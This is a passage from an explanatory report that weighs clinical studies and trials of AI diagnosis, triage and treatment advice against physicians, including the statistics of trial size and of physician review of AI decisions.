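The results from the four general-purpose models are stronger evidence than Doctorina's, because the researchers had no reason to favor them. The models' only instruction was "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient." All four still beat the physicians on diagnosis, and Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Doctorina on tests and treatment. Doctorina's questioning and the simulated patient both ran on o3, which might have made their exchanges go unusually well. But Kimi and Claude come from other companies and did nearly as well, so the shared model can't explain much of the AI systems' lead over the physicians.

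The physician baseline is the weaker side of the comparison. It comes from eight physicians, three of them still in training. Each typed through 30 cases in about six hours, or 12 minutes per patient including the written plan, without reference books. Their results also varied widely, with Doctorina beating one physician by two cases in 30 and another by 14. With so few physicians, the average depends a good deal on which ones took part.

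Nkansah and colleagues also found only a loose link between correct diagnoses and good plans. In 23 cases Doctorina named the right disease but its plan for tests or treatment fell short of "good", and in 14 it named the wrong disease but both plans were good or better. Many causes of a sore throat, for example, call for the same advice. The diagnostic scores that most studies report are therefore a poor guide to how well the AI would manage the patient.

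### Records of real patients

Two 2026 studies used real patients' charts. Science published the first in April. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave the records of 76 emergency patients to o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI (M3 Global Research). They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). Two attending physicians in internal medicine diagnosed the same patients. Two others judged the results without knowing which answers came from the AI (Fortune, 2026).

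In the early stages, o1-preview's diagnosis was right or very close in about 67% of cases, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for the physicians, according to the Science news report that Human Progress excerpts. That is about 51 patients against 38 to 42, so the lead is real but rests on around ten patients. The physicians were internists reading a chart, and an emergency physician standing next to the patient might have done better. However, o1-preview dates from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it.

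In a JAMA Network Open study the same month, Rao and colleagues found that LLMs were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at producing the differential, which a physician needs at the start (summarised in HealthDay, 2026). This need not contradict the Boston study, which compared the model with physicians, who also do badly at triage. An AI can be better than physicians when little is known and still be wrong about a third of the patients. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) concludes that such a model may give clinicians a good second opinion early in care, but should remain an adjunct until it has been tested prospectively.

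The second study tested MIRA, an agent that can look things up and place orders in a test copy of a hospital records system. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in Nature in 2026, reports that MIRA reached the right diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 emergency cases and did better than physicians on 311 matched cases. The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess. MIRA's results are a marked change from 2024, when Hager and colleagues found that general-purpose LLMs did worse than physicians on cases from the same database, and worse still when they had to gather the information step by step.

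For each patient, the researchers treated the main diagnosis coded in the record as the correct answer. They also extracted the admission examination findings, the tests that staff requested in the first 24 hours, the procedures and the medicines. This is a sensible way to score hundreds of cases, but, as is common with past records, an agent that is right where the hospital was wrong is marked wrong. MIRA also had examination findings that physicians had already collected, so it could look up whether a patient's abdomen was tender because a physician had pressed on it.

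MIRA was compared with two groups of physicians who worked under the same conditions as it did. The first group was four board-certified physicians at a German university hospital with 7 to 11 years in practice. The second was a radiologist, a blood cancer specialist and four residents, one of whom had only just passed the licensing exam. They were reading American records in an unfamiliar system, and radiologists do not routinely diagnose new emergency patients. Beating them is a lower bar than beating emergency physicians who see such patients every day.

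### Patients in a clinic

Google's research chatbot AMIE, which outperformed physicians in simulated consultations, has now talked to real patients. In Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic. AMIE took a history, summarised it for the patient to correct, and offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The clinician then received the transcript, summary and possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis.

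Ninety-eight patients completed both steps. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of them (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three for 73 patients (75%) and at the top for 55 (56%). Physicians who were not told whether a plan came from AMIE or a clinician found no significant difference between the two in the quality of the differential diagnosis or in how safe and appropriate the plans were. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

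AMIE easily outperformed physicians in the simulations, but not in Boston. One likely reason is that the simulations made physicians type, which few of them do with patients, while in Boston they worked as they normally would. They could also examine the patient and read the old records, and AMIE could do neither. Brodeur and colleagues think this explains why AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were longer and its plans less economical, since it makes sense to keep more possibilities open without an examination. Connecting AMIE to a hospital's records would remove some of that handicap. AMIE also ran on Gemini 2.5, which Google has since replaced, and halfway through the study the team switched to a smaller version because the larger one had become too slow.

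The study cannot show that AMIE and the clinicians are equally good. It had one arm, so every patient saw both, and nobody knows how the clinicians would have done without AMIE. Of the clinicians who said they had read the material, 57% thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. This affects the results in two ways:

- The answer key came from a chart that the clinician had helped to write after receiving AMIE's list. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the "truth" was largely a clinician's judgment. AMIE scored somewhat higher in these cases than in the 46 that a test had confirmed. That is what one would expect if its list had influenced some of the charts, although it would also happen if the untested complaints were simply easier.
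- The clinicians' own differentials came from the same charts. If they borrowed from AMIE, the two lists would look alike, and a blinded rater would be more likely to find no difference.

The blinding was also imperfect. To hide the source, the team cut both lists to the same length and put the plans in the same format. Raters still offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

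The safety result is encouraging but narrow. A physician watched every conversation live over a shared screen and could stop it if it seemed likely to cause harm or distress, but never did. The supervisor added something three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation lay in the future. No stops in 100 conversations is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30 in every 1,000 patients. The team also excluded many of the people most likely to trigger a stop, namely those who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Participants had to have English as their main language and access to a computer. Over half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, yet only 39% of participants said they were 50 or older.

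AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses rose as each conversation went on, whether or not it was right, and did not predict accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues point out that physicians have the same failing. But a system working without supervision has to judge when to hand a patient over, and AMIE's confidence would not be a reliable basis for that decision.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs many of its authors. Much of the evidence also comes from one hospital. The o1-preview patients, the MIRA records and the AMIE volunteers all came from Beth Israel Deaconess, where Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO next. A system that does well there could do worse at hospitals that write notes and choose tests differently.

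### Images that software reads alone

Emanuel and his co-authors leave radiology out of their forecast, but the first AI allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reads medical images. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 people with diabetes in ten primary care offices, comparing its results with those of an independent reading centre. It caught 87.2% of those with more than mild eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It could give no result for about 4% because the photographs were not good enough.

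These numbers look less impressive than the scores on the New England Journal cases, but they come from ordinary clinics where ordinary staff took the photographs. About a quarter of the people in the trial had the disease. In a group of 1,000 like them, the software would miss about 30 people who needed a specialist and refer about 70 who did not need one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what care people would otherwise get, and many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination.

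With chest X-rays, software can work alone on a much smaller share of the job. It would sign off the films that are clearly normal and leave the rest to a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested this on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, using a product tuned to miss almost no abnormal films. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal films, or 99.1%, while the radiologists' original reports had picked up only 72.3%. Because it was so cautious, it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal films. In total, it would have signed off 130 films without a radiologist, about 8.5% of all the films, and ten of those were abnormal, one of them critically.

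Changing the threshold can make the software clear more films, but it will then miss more disease. Both products are used to answer a single question about an image that someone has already decided to take, a task that doesn't include working out why the patient came.

### What text cases leave out

Working out why the patient came is often the hard part, as Schwamm's patient with the "dead" arm shows. In a written case, the writer has already done this. Doctorina's simulated patient had to be questioned, which is better, but it was instructed to answer briefly and truthfully and to stick to the facts of the case. Real patients forget things and contradict themselves. Two of the people who sat down with AMIE wanted help with something other than the complaint the clinic had booked them in for. One concern was about a pregnancy and the other about mental health, so the researchers had to exclude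 them. A written case would not include such a mismatch unless it was the point of the case.

Missing data are a related problem. An old record shows results only for the tests that somebody ordered. A missing test is informative too, since a physician who orders no scan has usually decided that the patient doesn't need one. An AI reading the record benefits from these decisions, but with a new patient it has to make them itself.

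Patients' own words can also change the result. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* tested several LLMs on the same vignettes in English and Polish. GPT-5 judged urgency correctly 93.1% of the time in English and 86.7% in Polish, while Llama 3.3 scored 93.1% and 75.9%. The study was too small to rule out chance, and the stronger model's accuracy dropped less. But the vignettes were tidy and carefully translated, and a frightened person who describes a stroke as "feeling funny" departs further from textbook language than those translations did.

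Missing a rare, dangerous disease is the error that patients and lawyers care about most, and none of these studies can measure how often AI would do so in ordinary practice. The New England Journal set has many rare diseases but no healthy patients who are merely worried. The Doctorina set covers everyday complaints, but its cases were deliberately chosen to be common conditions. The Boston clinic had a natural mix of patients but too few of them. If one urgent visit in 500 involved a dangerous disease (an invented but reasonable figure), the chance that 100 patients would include even one such case is about 18%. To show with reasonable confidence that an AI misses fewer than one in ten of these cases, researchers would need about 30 of them without a single miss, which means roughly 15,000 visits.

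A study that settled the question would enrol patients as they arrive at several hospitals and clinics, including people who are pregnant, old, mentally ill or not fluent in the local language. The AI and a physician would each see every patient without access to the other's notes, and the physician could consult books and colleagues as usual. Reviewers who had seen neither opinion would then determine the correct diagnosis from later tests and follow-up. Microsoft plans a study with part of this design at Beth Israel Deaconess, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones, but it has not given a start date. If the AI named the right disease at least as often as physicians over 15,000 or more such visits, and missed no more of the dangerous ones, Emanuel and his co-authors would be right about diagnosis.

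## Whether AI care improves patients' health

Emanuel and his co-authors expect patients to be healthier once AI diagnoses and prescribes better than physicians do. Topol and others who want physicians to stay in charge won't accept that claim until someone has measured the effect. The forecast of slow adoption doesn't depend on whether AI care makes patients healthier, but regulators and insurers have a good reason to wait until that is known.

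Few studies so far have measured whether AI care improves patients' health. AI has improved clinicians' notes and helped them find more cancers and growths. But in a large trial of an LLM in ordinary clinics, patients fared about as well with it as without it. Nobody has yet run a comparable trial of AI treating patients alone.

### From a better answer to a better result

Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, bases his caution about AI on the quality improvement movement, which has spent decades trying to improve care by measuring it. Hospitals hoped to find the processes of care that go with good outcomes, score themselves on those, and see patients do better. Ranji writes that some process measures did track outcomes closely, but hospitals widely adopted others on weak evidence. Many scores also left out things that patients care about, such as trust and unintended harm. He fears that researchers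 are repeating the mistake with AI, because they mostly score separate steps such as choosing the right test.

A hypothetical example shows how a large gain in diagnostic accuracy can produce a much smaller gain in health. Suppose AI raises the share of patients who get the right diagnosis from 70% to 85%. Of those 15 extra patients in every 100, suppose half would have had the same treatment anyway, as with many sore throats. If a third of the remaining 7.5 don't take the treatment, and it works for half of those who do, 2.5 patients in 100 are better off. Researchers would see the 15-point gain in a diagnostic study but could easily miss the 2.5-point gain in a study of patients' health.

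In a British trial, AI sped up chest X-ray reports, but delays elsewhere kept it from speeding up lung cancer diagnosis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors requested at five hospital groups. On days chosen at random, software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way. Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after 44 days with the software's sorting and 46 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their cancers were no less advanced with the sorting than without it.

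Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier, smaller study by members of the same team, radiographers read each X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Patients gained when the hospital reorganized its work, much as factories gained from electric motors only after rebuilding around them. In the later trial, the AI read X-rays on all days, so the result shows only the effect of sorting the queue, not whether AI helps radiologists see more.

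### The Kenyan clinics

The trial that Ranji cites comes closest to testing an LLM's effect on the health of ordinary patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private company. Clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to use the clinics' electronic record with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

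The assistant automatically checked what the officer typed and showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, with advice. The officer could accept, change or ignore the advice.

Between April and July 2025, 9,691 patients took part. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in telephoned them on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with the same unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures without seeing the patient's group or the AI's advice.

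Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the AI and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1 (no effect), so the result is not statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more in every 1,000 patients.

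It looks odd that the AI did slightly worse on the raw count and better after adjustment. This can happen when the two groups' patients come from different clinics, as in this example with invented numbers:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 10 of 250 (4.0%) | 24 of 750 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 750 (1.2%) | 2 of 250 (0.8%) |
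| Both clinics | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. In Kenya, the researchers assigned officers, not patients, to the two groups, which left each clinic's patients unevenly split between them. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the comparison group's. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the AI and 90 saw one with it. An adjusted comparison is fairer in these conditions. But the whole trial had fewer than 200 failures, and the estimate changes direction with the method of analysis, so it is weak evidence of benefit.

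Expert reviewers also graded the records of 2,000 consultations. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Ranji interprets the trial as showing better process without better outcomes. Some of the improvement in process may reflect better notes rather than better care, because officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, while the AI cost 4 cents.

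The trial provides little evidence about AI working alone, since the officers made every decision. Reviewers looked at 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Emanuel and his co-authors could reasonably argue that the trial measured how often clinicians fail to make full use of good advice.

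That is one possible explanation for the null result. Another is that advice can look sound on paper without changing what happens to the patient. Many failures may also have causes that no advice could remove, such as a viral fever that lasts more than two weeks. Letting the AI decide would stop officers from ignoring its advice, but it would not shorten the fever, and somebody would still have to examine the patient and type in the findings. Two weeks is also too short to see any benefit from treating blood pressure. The comparison was with clinical officers, not physicians, and GPT-4o is now well behind the best models.

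### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a trial that could detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That is a lot to ask of software that only gives advice. A fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, which is a fifth, would still matter across millions of visits. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

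where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 0.020 and 0.016, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0353 ÷ 0.000016, or about 17,300 patients in each group.

That number would be enough if researchers assigned each patient to a group separately. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 100 patients of one clinician provide less information than 100 patients of 100 clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients needed by 1.5, and expected to lose 10% of patients before the end of the trial. On the same assumptions, the trial would need about 28,900 patients in each group, or 58,000 in all, six times as many as took part.

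Effects on hospital admissions and deaths are even harder to detect. Among the patients analysed, 17 without the AI and 14 with it died or were admitted to hospital. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

### Chatbots that deal with patients directly

In two randomised trials, unlike in the Kenyan study, the AI talked to patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with PreA before seeing a specialist. It took a history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields. One group used PreA alone,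 one used it with a staff member's help and one did not use it.

Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average for patients who had used PreA without staff help and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it, a drop of 29%. Patients who had used PreA found it easier to communicate with the specialist (3.99 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), though they knew whether they had used the chatbot. Specialists rated PreA's reports much more useful for coordinating care (3.69 against 1.73), but the comparison report gave only the patient's age and sex. Staff help made no difference to any of these results, which is good evidence that an LLM can take a usable history from ordinary patients by itself. PreA's reports seldom contradicted the specialists' notes in cases where the specialists had written them.

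None of these measures is a health outcome. Tao and colleagues also could not distinguish the specialists' notes in the PreA group from the others by their diagnoses, tests or treatments. They take this as reassurance that specialists were not simply copying the chatbot. It also makes a large effect on health unlikely, because patients seem to have received much the same care, only faster. Specialists in the trial saw about 15% more patients per shift than matched colleagues outside it. Topol's worry that saved time will be filled with appointments looks well founded, although in a crowded hospital the extra appointments benefit the people who get them.

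The other trial, by Heinz and colleagues, did measure how patients felt. Xi (2026) summarises it in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*. Adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of an eating disorder either used a generative AI chatbot or went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell more among those who used the chatbot, so patients did benefit from AI in something close to a clinician's role. A waiting list is a weak comparison, though, because people on it know they are getting nothing yet. The result supports offering the chatbot to people who would otherwise have no therapist, but the trial didn't test whether a therapist would have done better.

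Google has begun a randomized study that could go further than the small, earlier Boston trial of AMIE, which had no comparison group. In February, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced that the company would work with Included Health, an American provider of online care. The researchers will randomly assign consenting patients across the country and compare AI that manages patient interactions with standard clinical practice. In June, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (Schaekermann, 2026) reported that the study had launched. Neither announcement includes results, the number of patients, the main outcome or a finishing date.

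How much the study can settle depends on which outcomes Google measures. If it measures satisfaction and the length of visits, it will repeat the Chinese trial on a larger scale. Online care also suits an AI unusually well, because a physician cannot physically examine the patient online either. A good result there would not carry over to a clinic where staff can examine patients in person.

### Cancer screening

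The best evidence that AI improves something close to health comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram for risk and sent it to one or two radiologists, according to Lund University. It also marked suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports early results of 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading for radiologists.

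Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, since some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause trouble. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due. If AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) covered 105,934 women and reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

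The researchers decided beforehand that AI would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with ordinary screening, and it passed narrowly. They did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, though there were fewer invasive ones with AI (75) than without it (89). Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, and the two were equally good at clearing healthy women. The effect on deaths from breast cancer, which screening is meant to prevent, will take much longer to measure.

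In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested a system in which AI alone cleared the mammograms it scored as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Compared with ordinary double reading of the same 31,301 women's mammograms, the system reduced reading work by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it called back 15% more women for further tests, and so did not meet the trial's criterion for recalls. Because every woman's mammograms went through both systems, the trial could compare detection precisely but could not show which system leaves women healthier.

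The evidence for colonoscopy is similar. A meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 people, cited in *Colorectal Cancer*, found that software that points out growths during the procedure raised detection of adenomas, which can turn into cancer, by a fifth. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* notes that the software's effect on later cancers is still unknown. For these narrow tasks, at least, the link between finding something and helping the patient is fairly well understood, but there is no such record for an LLM that improves the list of possible causes of a patient's tiredness.

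### People who ask a chatbot on their own

Many patients already use AI for health information without waiting for trials. In a 2026 KFF survey cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of people who use AI this way said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. That group is using AI for part of what a triage nurse does.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written with doctors, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Each person had to work out what was wrong and what to do, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked. The researchers concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgment than with the chatbots.

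*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 94.5% when the AI worked directly from the written case to 34.5% when a member of the public relayed it. The paper attributes most of the drop to people omitting or misdescribing important details. These figures quantify Schwamm's objection, although the participants were reading about an illness rather than experiencing one. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

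Breda and colleagues at Google then tried to fix the problem by having the AI lead the conversation. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who had described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot. The plainest version let the user lead, as most chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before settling on a list of possible diagnoses, and they were about 28% more accurate on average. Whether they followed a standard medical interview or chose their own questions made little difference.

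For 517 of these users, clinicians read the same conversations and wrote their own lists, and the AI's top five included the right diagnosis significantly more often than the clinicians' lists did. The clinicians could not ask questions, which was a serious handicap. A diagnosis counted as right if it matched what the user said a clinician had told them, and fewer than one user in ten reported one. But the randomised comparison between versions of the chatbot doesn't depend on the clinicians' lists, and it suggests that much of the failure in Bean's study came from the design of the conversation, which developers can change.

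Judging urgency may be harder for chatbots than diagnosis. It can also matter more, since a person who wrongly thinks their chest pain is heartburn will probably be fine if the chatbot still sends them to hospital. *CARE-Bench* cites a January 2026 test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, which then ran on a small GPT-5 model. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Making it more cautious would reduce the first figure but increase the second. The researchers typed in the cases themselves, so the errors weren't caused by patients' confusion.

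AI symptom checkers, an older approach, have done better. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) reports that Cotte and colleagues studied one and found that people were less uncertain after using it and made more appropriate use of health services. The researchers looked at the care people sought as well as the care they had intended to seek. But symptoms also become clearer with time, and a study of how people's plans change cannot easily separate that from the effect of the software. None of the studies of chatbot users followed them long enough to learn whether using the chatbot had improved or harmed their health.

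### What supporters of AI alone can reply

Emanuel blames the shortage of trials on unsettled rules. This is a fair explanation of why nobody has tested AI alone on a large scale, but it is less convincing than it was, because the Chinese hospitals ran a trial in which patients used a chatbot without staff help, and Google's study is under way. The rules also don't explain why the result in Kenya wasn't better, since the officers there were free to follow every piece of advice.

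Supporters can also point out that physicians make errors, which health systems rarely measure but which can be seen in these trials' comparison groups. In the Swedish comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram and still missed about a quarter of the cancers. Of the 558 people in the British trial who turned out to have lung cancer, 86 had an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal, and the AI had flagged something on 53 of those. However, some of the tumours may have been too small to see, and false alarms were common. When experts reviewed the cases in which the AI and the radiologist disagreed, about three quarters needed no action.

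The forecasters' strongest argument is that AI could take over without making patients healthier than physicians do. If patients do equally well and the AI costs a few cents a visit, many health systems will find that good enough. But proving that patients do equally well is no easier than proving that they do better. To rule out a rise in treatment failure from 2.0% to 2.4%, a trial needs about 19,200 patients in each group, or about 32,000 with the Kenyan trial's allowances for clustering and dropout.

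The decisive trial would compare AI alone, clinicians alone and clinicians with AI. It would need about 32,000 ordinary patients in each group, or 96,000 in all, followed for several months. The Kenyan clinics together enrolled about 800 patients a week, so 60 similar clinics could finish enrolling in seven or eight months, well before 2030. If patients treated by AI alone did as well as those treated by clinicians alone, the case for letting AI work alone would be very strong. Showing that AI alone is the best care would also require its patients to do better than those treated by clinicians with AI.

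## Whether a supervising doctor makes AI safer or worse

Emanuel and his co-authors expect that once AI is good enough, physicians' corrections will make care worse, while the AMA wants a physician to stay in control. The slow-adoption forecast could be right either way, but requiring physicians to approve every decision would slow adoption, because AI could then handle only as many cases as physicians had time to review.

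In recent experiments on written cases, physicians who could consult AI usually did better than those who could not. Where researchers also scored a strong AI alone, it generally did better still. In an experiment where the AI was weaker than the physicians, they clearly improved on its performance.

### When checking adds errors

Whether review helps depends on the three rates introduced with Emanuel's example: the AI's error rate (e), the share of its errors that the physician catches (c) and the share of its correct decisions that the physician wrongly overrules (w). After review, the error rate is

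e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

After review, the remaining errors are the AI's errors that the physician misses plus the errors the physician adds by overruling correct decisions. Suppose a physician catches 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 3% of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 6% of decisions stay wrong and the physician adds errors in another 2.7%, so review cuts the error rate to 8.7%. But review raises a 5% error rate to 5.85%, and a 1% error rate to about 3.6%. Review stops helping when the AI's error rate falls below w ÷ (c + w), where c is the share of errors the physician catches and w is the share of correct decisions the physician wrongly overrules. In this example, that threshold is about 7%.

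That threshold depends only on the ratio of w to c, so it would be the same for a physician who intervened twice as often, catching 80% of errors and spoiling 6% of correct decisions. Instructing reviewers to intervene more will therefore not raise the threshold unless they also become better at distinguishing errors from correct decisions.

The formula weights all errors equally. If each error the physician caught would have done five times as much harm as each error the physician added, review would be worthwhile until the AI's error rate fell to about 1.5%. The formula also treats c and w as fixed, but they vary. A physician who trusts the AI more will overrule it less, which lowers both. Lack of time lowers c, and good training might raise it. If the physician approves everything, c and w are both zero, and review only adds cost.

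*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to calculate both rates. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, an LLM system that looks up and cites guidelines and textbooks. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

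CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so c was 34%. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, they finished with a wrong answer in 67, so w was 10%. Their overall error rate was 17.4%, higher than CORA's. At those rates, a physician's check would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than about 24% of decisions.

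However, these physicians had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, and 61 of the 67 spoiled decisions came from sticking to a wrong answer. A physician who starts from the AI's answer would probably overrule it less often, and might also catch fewer of its errors. Exam-style questions also leave out whatever a physician could learn by examining the patient.

### Harmful advice and the advice nobody gave

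NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice, measures the severity that the simple formula leaves out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) built it from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist, who replies after reading the patient's record. Physicians searched 4,356 of these for suitable cases and altered details to protect the patients' identities. Specialists then approved 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. The cases keep much of the uncertainty and distraction of real questions, although the reviewers added missing details to some.

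Eight LLMs proposed things a physician might do, such as order a test or start a drug, and physicians merged the proposals into an answer key of 4,249 actions. Three board-certified physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scored 7 or more was an error of omission, and recommending one that scored 3 or less was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed it was severe. An LLM then matched each system's written advice to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

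In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to a cancer drug infusion and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the weaker answer, suggesting that she go ahead with a slower infusion and protective medicines.

Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The four safest systems were clinical products that search medical sources before answering. All the models did worse when physicians changed details that should not have affected the advice.

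More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are harder for a reviewing physician to catch than a dangerous drug that appears in the plan. To notice a missing test, the physician has to work out what the plan should have contained, and that takes much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

These percentages probably overstate the harm patients would suffer. The strict grading often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might have provided anyway.

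### What 101 physicians did with the advice

In April 2026 Wu and colleagues tested whether AI helped physicians with the same cases. 101 attending physicians, mostly internists, family doctors and emergency physicians, each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. Plans gained points for including the actions that experts wanted and lost points for inappropriate ones, with a severe error counting 24 times as much as a mild one.

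Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than frontier models alone. Some sent the AI no messages, and the rest averaged only 1.8 per case. In the chat logs, GPT-5.4 had often suggested something appropriate that the physician then left out of the plan.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if they had included all of GPT-5.4's suggestions. These combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers in those chats, so the physicians had thought of useful things that the AI had not mentioned. But GPT-5.4 was answering brief questions, so the calculation doesn't show whether the combined plans would beat an AI given the whole task. The scoring also favoured long plans because it ignored cost.

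The result suggests a different kind of supervision, in which the physician can add to the AI's plan but needs a strong reason to delete anything. This would keep physicians from carelessly deleting correct advice, but not from adding something harmful.

### Physicians with AI and AI alone

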